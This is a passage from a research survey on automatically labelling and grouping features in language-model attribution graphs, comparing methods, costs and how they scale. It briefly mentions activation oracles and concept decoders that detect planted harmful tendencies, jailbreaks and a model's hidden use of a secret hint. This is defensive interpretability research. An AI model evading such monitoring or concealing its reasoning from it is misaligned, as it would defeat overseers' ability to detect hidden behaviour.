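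For the fixed-setting column for labelled groups, the researchers amplified every group by the same large amount. For the best-setting column, they tried up to seven combinations of groups and a range of strengths, and counted a success if any of them worked. The random sets also had several attempts, though not the seven combinations, so retries probably don't account for the whole gap between labelled groups and random sets. The higher best-setting figures show that the right groups are among the labelled ones, but not that a researcher could pick them in advance.

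The best combination of features to change usually left out those for the thing named in the prompt. For US states, changing the state and capital features together worked for 43.6% of pairs, but changing the city features as well lowered this to about 31%. Changing the city features alone worked for 8.3%. City features seem to represent the input, while state and capital features seem more closely related to the answer. This is a practical reason to put "Dallas" and "Texas" in separate groups, which ADAG's clustering did not do.

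Failed swaps can also expose a misleading label. The researchers tried to change an answer about Windows to the founder of Oculus by amplifying the features in the "company" groups, but the model began to talk about the Rift, an Oculus headset. The features evidently had something to do with Oculus, but they promoted its product instead of leading to its founder.

The pipeline also labelled features less consistently for some subjects than for others. Among features that appeared in the graphs of two different states, it put 7.3% into groups with unrelated meanings. For books, the rate was 39.7%. Birardi and Paulo attribute this higher rate to the difficulty of matching literary names automatically.

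### Giving the descriptions to a language model

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature in the usual way, from five passages that activate it strongly and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then reads the descriptions, together with the prompt and the model's three likeliest next tokens, and sorts the features in three stages:

1. It takes the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and names them. It can leave out features that don't seem relevant.
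2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds them to the existing groups where they fit. It rarely creates a new group at this point.
3. It reviews all the groups, merging duplicates, moving misplaced features and dropping groups that have nothing to do with the prompt.

The instructions contain much of what human annotators have learned from reading graphs. Features that promote a concept must be grouped separately from features that represent it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are different groups. Features for prepositions and sentence structure usually remain ungrouped. How finely the model should divide concepts depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, it can group several neighbouring states together but should keep Texas separate.

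Patel and colleagues compared the result with existing human annotations of 15 graphs, which covered analogies, grammar, simple sums and facts in several languages. They tested each group in two ways. In feature detection, a language model read a description of the group and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate members of the group.

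| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The pipeline's advantage in feature detection is probably smaller than it looks, because the wrong options were ungrouped features from the same graph. A person who grouped 34 features may have left out dozens of other relevant ones to save time, so a wrong option for "Texas" could be another Texas feature. When the pipeline sorts the whole graph, it groups most such features, so fewer are left to serve as wrong options. This would explain why its score rises from about 82% to 93% when it is given every feature.

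Feature detection also suits the pipeline because the pipeline forms groups from descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group resemble one another. Text detection depends more on what activates the features, and on that test the pipeline's groups and the human groups scored about the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, 72.0% to 70.9%.

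The capitals questions allow a more specific check because the intermediate step is known. For each of the 100 prompts, Patel and colleagues looked in the transcoder graph for a group named after the right state or country. The pipeline found one for 97 prompts. For two of the other three, the graph contained relevant features that the pipeline had missed, and for the third it contained no relevant features. This result is more useful than the description scores, because a graph without "Texas" would not explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

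When the researchers then set the intermediate group's activations to zero, the probability of the right answer generally fell, and when they doubled the activations, it rose. This happened even on prompts the model had originally answered wrongly. The groups therefore affect the answer in the direction we would expect if they supplied the state or country.

But the 97 may partly reflect how well the instructions suit this kind of question. They give neighbouring states as an example of a group worth keeping, and "say California" as an example of a good name. On addition problems, the pipeline's groups also scored well in detection, but hardly any had names that described a step in the arithmetic.

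### How the methods compare

The three methods form groups from quite different information:

| Method | Groups nodes by | Ignores when grouping | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Which prompt tokens drive them and which answers they promote | Links between nodes; text unlike the chosen prompts | Set one cluster to zero |
| Probe prompting | Where they are active on a few related prompts | Links between nodes; ordinary text | Replace one answer's groups with another's |
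| Patel and colleagues | Written descriptions of what activates them and what they promote | Links between nodes; layer and token position | Set the intermediate group to zero or double it |

None of these methods uses the edges between nodes to form the groups, although the edges make the graph a circuit. A person reading a graph often follows the edges backwards from the answer to find what activated each node. Two "Texas" features with identical descriptions could play different roles if one fed into "say Austin" and the other had no effect, and only the edges would show this.

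The description scores for ADAG and for the pipeline of Patel and colleagues test whether a label fits its group, but only interventions can show whether the group influences the answer. Probe prompting has no description scores and relies on its swaps alone. Zeroing a group gives the weakest evidence of these interventions, because a model can lose the right answer for many reasons. In the swap experiments, random features removed the original answer for 74% to 88% of pairs, depending on the subject, but almost never produced the intended new one. Those swaps also amplified features strongly, which is more disruptive than zeroing a cluster. ADAG's results are more convincing than this comparison might suggest, since zeroing most of its clusters had very little effect.

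Producing a particular new answer is harder to do by accident, so it is good evidence that a group carries information about Texas, and not merely that the model needs the group. But a successful swap is little evidence that every feature in the group belongs there, as the gap between 4 and 96 features shows. Removing features one at a time and checking whether the swap still works would test this.

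### Can human groups serve as the standard?

Several of these results depend on agreement with groups that people made. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such agreement. The researchers built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that studies the attention heads and MLP blocks in a circuit. It designs prompts, examines attention patterns and swaps activations between prompts, then writes a description of each component. The same model groups the components by their descriptions. The researchers compared the results with human accounts of six circuits.

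The agent, which made an average of 14 tool calls per component, seemed to do fairly well, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and wrote its answer in one go. This may be because the model didn't need the experiments. Haklay and colleagues found signs that it had memorised the published account of at least one circuit and that it could guess others from superficial clues.

The human accounts could also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published label would have scored lower despite being more accurate.

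The Dallas prompt is especially prone to this problem because its circuit is one of the best known. A language model trained on text about the circuit could name a "Texas" group without relying much on the features. ADAG and probe prompting are less prone to it, since they form groups with formulas and fixed rules and use the language model only to write the labels or the probes. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini forms the groups itself and has access to the prompt. Its instructions are to take names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt, which should help. A stronger check would be to give it the Dallas prompt with features from an unrelated graph and count how often it still reports a "Texas" group.

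Haklay and colleagues propose testing a group without a human account, by checking whether its components are functionally interchangeable. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. This test would catch groups whose components merely have similar descriptions. But it may be too strict for a supernode such as "Texas", because each of its features covers only part of the concept and the features may be useful only in combination.

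## How well does automated interpretation hold up on larger circuits and models?

Automated interpretation has to work for SAEs or transcoders with more features, graphs with more nodes, longer or less familiar tasks, and larger models. Describing more features and grouping more nodes has proved affordable. Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed, and there is little evidence from larger models.

### More features to describe

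*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates that describing a million features costs $200 with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. This may be too low, because each description draws on 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1.28 billion tokens for a million features. At the price implied by the paper's scoring estimates, reading them would cost about $440.

Either way, scoring the descriptions costs far more than writing them. Detection scores for the same million features would cost about $5,900 with Llama as the judge and $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulation with Claude, one token at a time, would cost about $2.2 million. At the lower rates, an SAE with 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would cost about $6,800 to describe and $200,000 to score by detection. These are 2024 prices, so the costs would probably be lower now.

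A bigger obstacle is that many of the extra features are rarely or never active. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million features multiplied the total by 8.5, but the number of live features by only about 4.6. The researchers expected better training to reduce the share of dead features. They also found that rarer concepts need a larger SAE to have their own feature, and described their set of features as incomplete.

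Live features can also be too rare to describe well. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with about 10% in an SAE with 16,000. The pipeline shows the explainer 40 active passages and tests the description on another 100, so a feature active about 200 times or fewer provides few or no extra examples. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share of these rare features fell from 30% to 15%. Finding enough examples therefore depends partly on choosing the right text, and a larger budget for language models doesn't solve that problem.

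### More nodes in each graph

According to Birardi and Paulo, the attribution graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma 2 2B usually contains between 600 and 5,000 features. Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, and only because people leave out most of the features. The human annotations in the previous section's comparison covered an average of 34 features per graph.

Patel and colleagues report what their pipeline costs at two densities, with GPT-5 mini describing and grouping the features. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the bill for a large collection:

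| Method | One graph | 1,000 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher | 1–2 hours | 1,000–2,000 hours |
| Pipeline, 40–80 features | about $0.05 | about $50 |
| Pipeline, about 585 features | about $0.60 | about $600 |

One person working full-time would need between six months and a year to annotate 1,000 graphs. The pipeline costs roughly a tenth of a cent per feature at both densities, so a graph with 5,000 features should cost about $5, and 1,000 such graphs about $5,000.

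These figures leave out the computing needed to produce the graphs. Birardi and Paulo's method takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU to build one graph, run the probes and group the features, or about 230 to 400 GPU-hours for 1,000 graphs. Tracing neurons can be much faster. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per prompt, although their prompts were very short and their GPUs were more powerful.

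Having the pipeline group the whole graph instead of the top 50 features doesn't seem to reduce quality, since text detection scores were about the same in the previous section's comparison. But it hardly changes the diagram. The average number of groups rose from 7.1 to 8.3, while the average group grew from 4 features to 26. Most of the added features joined existing groups, and nobody has shown that they all contribute to the step their group is named after.

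### A search through 1,000 graphs

Cheap annotation lets researchers look for interesting circuits without choosing the prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off mid-sentence. They kept only passages where Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token was correct, was a meaningful word, and had a probability of at most 80%. The pipeline annotated the graphs at the lower density, and GPT-5.4 then rated each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including whether it contained a hidden intermediate step and whether the mechanism was unexpected. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs to review themselves and found two interesting.

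One of the two came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completed with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", and Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "Fork" is common in river names, so a model would need to represent rivers to predict it. Suppressing the river features after "Fork" and checking whether the model still named a river would help to separate the two explanations.

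The other prompt was about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best". The model's most likely completions were all award categories, and the graph had a separate group for each, including animation and documentary. This suggests the model promotes several answers in parallel.

Two useful graphs out of 1,000 is a low yield, but the filter may have missed many others, because nobody reviewed the 990 it rejected. GPT-5.4 saw only the prompt, the prediction, the names of the groups and some feature descriptions, so it had to judge whether a mechanism was unexpected without seeing the edges between groups. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected graphs would give an estimate of how many useful ones it missed.

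For comparison, researchers at Anthropic found their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two rates measure different things, because the researchers chose the prompts themselves and studied each graph by hand, and because an explanation can be satisfying without being surprising. Still, the Anthropic figure implies that most graphs didn't yield a good explanation, even with expert attention.

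### Labels that miss the arithmetic

Addition is a harder test for automated labels than questions about capitals, because the steps have no obvious names in ordinary text. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found two parallel routes for addition, one that computes the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 sums to see whether it would find anything similar.

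When a language model sorted the 1,885 group names by type, only 12 described a step in the arithmetic. About 65% referred to symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign" or a particular digit, and 29% referred to a number to be produced. Others were vague or irrelevant, such as "year digits" and "digits and currency". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection, compared with 10% for guessing. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

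The prompts may explain some of the failure. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the first digit of 519. The last digits of 114 and 405 barely affect that first digit, so a route for computing the last digit of the sum might not appear in the graph. But the route for estimating the sum's size should have appeared, and the labels didn't describe it either.

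ADAG did better on sums because its labels come from the sums themselves instead of ordinary text. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from their 10,000 addition circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 256 clusters. The circuit for 18 + 24 included a cluster labelled "sums near 42", which was active mainly when the answer was close to 40 or 140, and another that was active when the answer was even. Both are recognisable parts of a method for adding numbers. Other clusters had labels that fit the prompt badly, such as "first operand 86".

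The interventions were less conclusive. Neither zeroing nor doubling any cluster changed the model's top answer from 42. Some effects were in the right direction. Zeroing the cluster for even answers raised the probability of 41 to 2.8% and of 43 to 1.5%, whereas both were negligible after most other interventions.

One likely reason is that many clusters contribute to the same answer. With most clusters zeroed, the model gave 42 a probability of about 92% and its nearest rival, 18, about 8%, so the logit of 42 was about 2.5 higher. If a cluster contributes 0.5 to that gap, removing it leaves a gap of 2, and the model still answers 42 with a probability of about 88%. Testing one cluster at a time could therefore leave the answer unchanged even when the cluster's label is correct. Larger circuits probably have more of this redundancy, so researchers will need to test combinations of clusters,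 and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of clusters.

### Longer answers

In most of these experiments, the model has to produce only a single word or number. Arora and colleagues also studied whole replies. In their prompt, a hurried user complains about earlier advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take next, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives a dangerous answer. They traced circuits for about 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then set clusters to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, generated 50 replies each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which were harmful. Without any intervention, it judged 28% of the replies harmful.

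| Label of the cluster | Harmful replies when zeroed | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The method found neurons that control the behaviour. Removing the first cluster, which has only 13 neurons, more than tripled the rate of harmful replies, though it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The second cluster responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, which few people would have guessed mattered.

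The labels are less reliable, and two of them would have misled anyone using them to decide which neurons to switch off. If the neurons labeled "medication safety deflection" steered the model away from dangerous advice, removing them should have made harmful replies more common, but it eliminated those replies. Removing the neurons labeled "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful replies rarer, but it doubled their rate.

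This may be because the circuits explain only the first token of the reply. A cluster's effect on the opening word can differ considerably from its effect on the advice that follows. Explaining a whole 500-token reply would require 500 graphs, one for each token. Labelling them at $0.60 each would cost $300, and someone would still have to combine them into one explanation.

Longer prompts also make each graph bigger. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so before pruning, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so the longer prompt would have about 10,000 times as many.

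Rules designed for short prompts may not carry over either. Birardi and Paulo's method relies on a list of 87 English function words, and they found that it doesn't work properly in French. An earlier post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, does not claim that it will work unchanged on long chains of reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models.

### Larger models

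Learned features have worked in large commercial models. Templeton and colleagues found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku followed in 2025. But people grouped and labelled the nodes in those graphs by hand. Automatic grouping has mostly been tested on small open models. Patel and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, as did Birardi and Paulo, and ADAG was tested on Llama 3.1 8B.

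One exception is in an appendix to the ADAG paper, where Arora and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters as the Llama model. Although Qwen3 32B has more neurons, its circuit was cleaner overall. The main parts were a broad cluster for capitals, clusters for individual states, and a cluster that suppresses state names.

The interventions also had clearer effects. On the Dallas prompt, zeroing the cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%, compared with 52.7% for the corresponding intervention in the Llama model. Qwen3 instead predicted the beginnings of other names, such as "Sac", presumably for Sacramento. Zeroing its broad capitals cluster cut the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%. Zeroing any one of the other 14 clusters in the table barely changed the probability, which stayed above 99%.

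The labels did not improve in the same way. The broad cluster is called "Sacramento S-capitals", although the model needs it to answer "Austin". The label "Austin Dallas capital" combines the city in the question with the answer, so the intermediate step, Texas, is even harder to see than in the Llama circuit. Arora and colleagues also used a different explainer, Claude Haiku 4.5, because they had no version of their fine-tuned one that would work with Qwen3's tokens.

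This result shows that the method can run on a 32-billion-parameter model and find neurons that affect its output. It covers only one familiar task, and the published interventions are for one prompt, so it can't show that circuits generally become cleaner as models grow. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen with scale. This could happen even if circuits for simple facts become cleaner, because larger models might also do things that are much harder to trace.

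Neurons have a practical advantage here because they don't require a new SAE or transcoder for each model. Ameisen and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable money and effort. This is worthwhile if many people will study the same model, but less so if its developer will soon replace it.

### What cheaper labels cannot repair

Even perfect labels for every node would leave gaps, because the graph omits some of the computation. The most visible gaps are error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so anyone tracing the answer backwards has to stop there. Improving the explainer doesn't shrink these nodes, though a larger or better-trained transcoder can.

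Dead features leave gaps that are harder to see. They never activate, so they can't appear in a graph. If no other feature represents the same concept, that concept ends up in an error node or is spread thinly across features with other labels.

The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had very little influence on the answer in the graph, so a reader could easily conclude that the model ignored it. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend. Kamath and colleagues have since added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs, but this gives readers, and any automated pipeline, more to interpret.

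Pruning a graph with Ameisen and colleagues' default settings cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The cheapest annotations, at $0.05 a graph, depend on even heavier pruning. Patel and colleagues keep only the 40 to 80 most influential features in these graphs, and for one of their 100 prompts about capitals, no feature for the intermediate state or country survived. Many weak features can also matter together, but pruning is likely to remove them because each looks unimportant on its own.

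Finally, each graph describes only one prompt, so even after the graphs are labelled, someone still has to work out which steps they share. ADAG helps by forming its clusters across a set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the fixed connections between features, which apply to every prompt, and used them to explain how a model adds small numbers. For other behaviours, these connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs.

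### Asking a model about activations directly

Researchers can also avoid labelling nodes by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, such as "What is the model about to do?" Arora and colleagues mention this as an alternative to pipelines like theirs and cite two systems, both from December 2025.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to answer several kinds of question about activations, including classification tasks and predicting the surrounding text. They tested the oracles on models that had learned something extra in later training, such as facts about invented people or a harmful tendency. The oracles could often recover this information even when it didn't appear in the prompt, although they had not been trained on activations from such models.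 On four tasks of this kind, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and they were the best method overall on three. Performance improved as the training questions became more varied.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Vincent Huang, Choi and colleagues used an encoder to turn a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder to answer questions using only this list. They first trained the pair to predict a model's behaviour on large amounts of ordinary text, and then to answer questions. The system could detect jailbreaks and a model's use of a secret hint. With more training data, the concept descriptions became more accurate and the answers improved.

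These systems scale well in one respect, since a person can ask about an activation without first labelling millions of features or tracing a graph. But it is harder to tell why an answer is right. Suppose someone gives an oracle the activations at the end of the Dallas prompt and asks which state they represent. The oracle might answer "Texas" because the model had computed the state. It might also detect "Dallas" in the activations and supply "Texas" from its own knowledge. It would then answer "Texas" even if the model had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

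Karvonen and colleagues ruled out some of these shortcuts by testing for information that isn't in the prompt. They could check the answers because they had planted the information. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour have no known answer to check against, and an oracle can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A reader can inspect the list of concepts in a predictive concept decoder, but each concept needs a description, which brings back the problems of writing and scoring labels.

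Even a correct answer from the oracle may describe information that the model contains but doesn't use. To check whether the model uses it, researchers would have to intervene on the model, for example by replacing its "Texas" features with "California" ones while leaving "Dallas" in the prompt. If the oracle's answer changed to "California" and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", the oracle would probably be reading the intermediate step. Researchers test a labelled group in a circuit with the same kind of experiment, so those who ask a model directly avoid the labelling but still have to check the answer.
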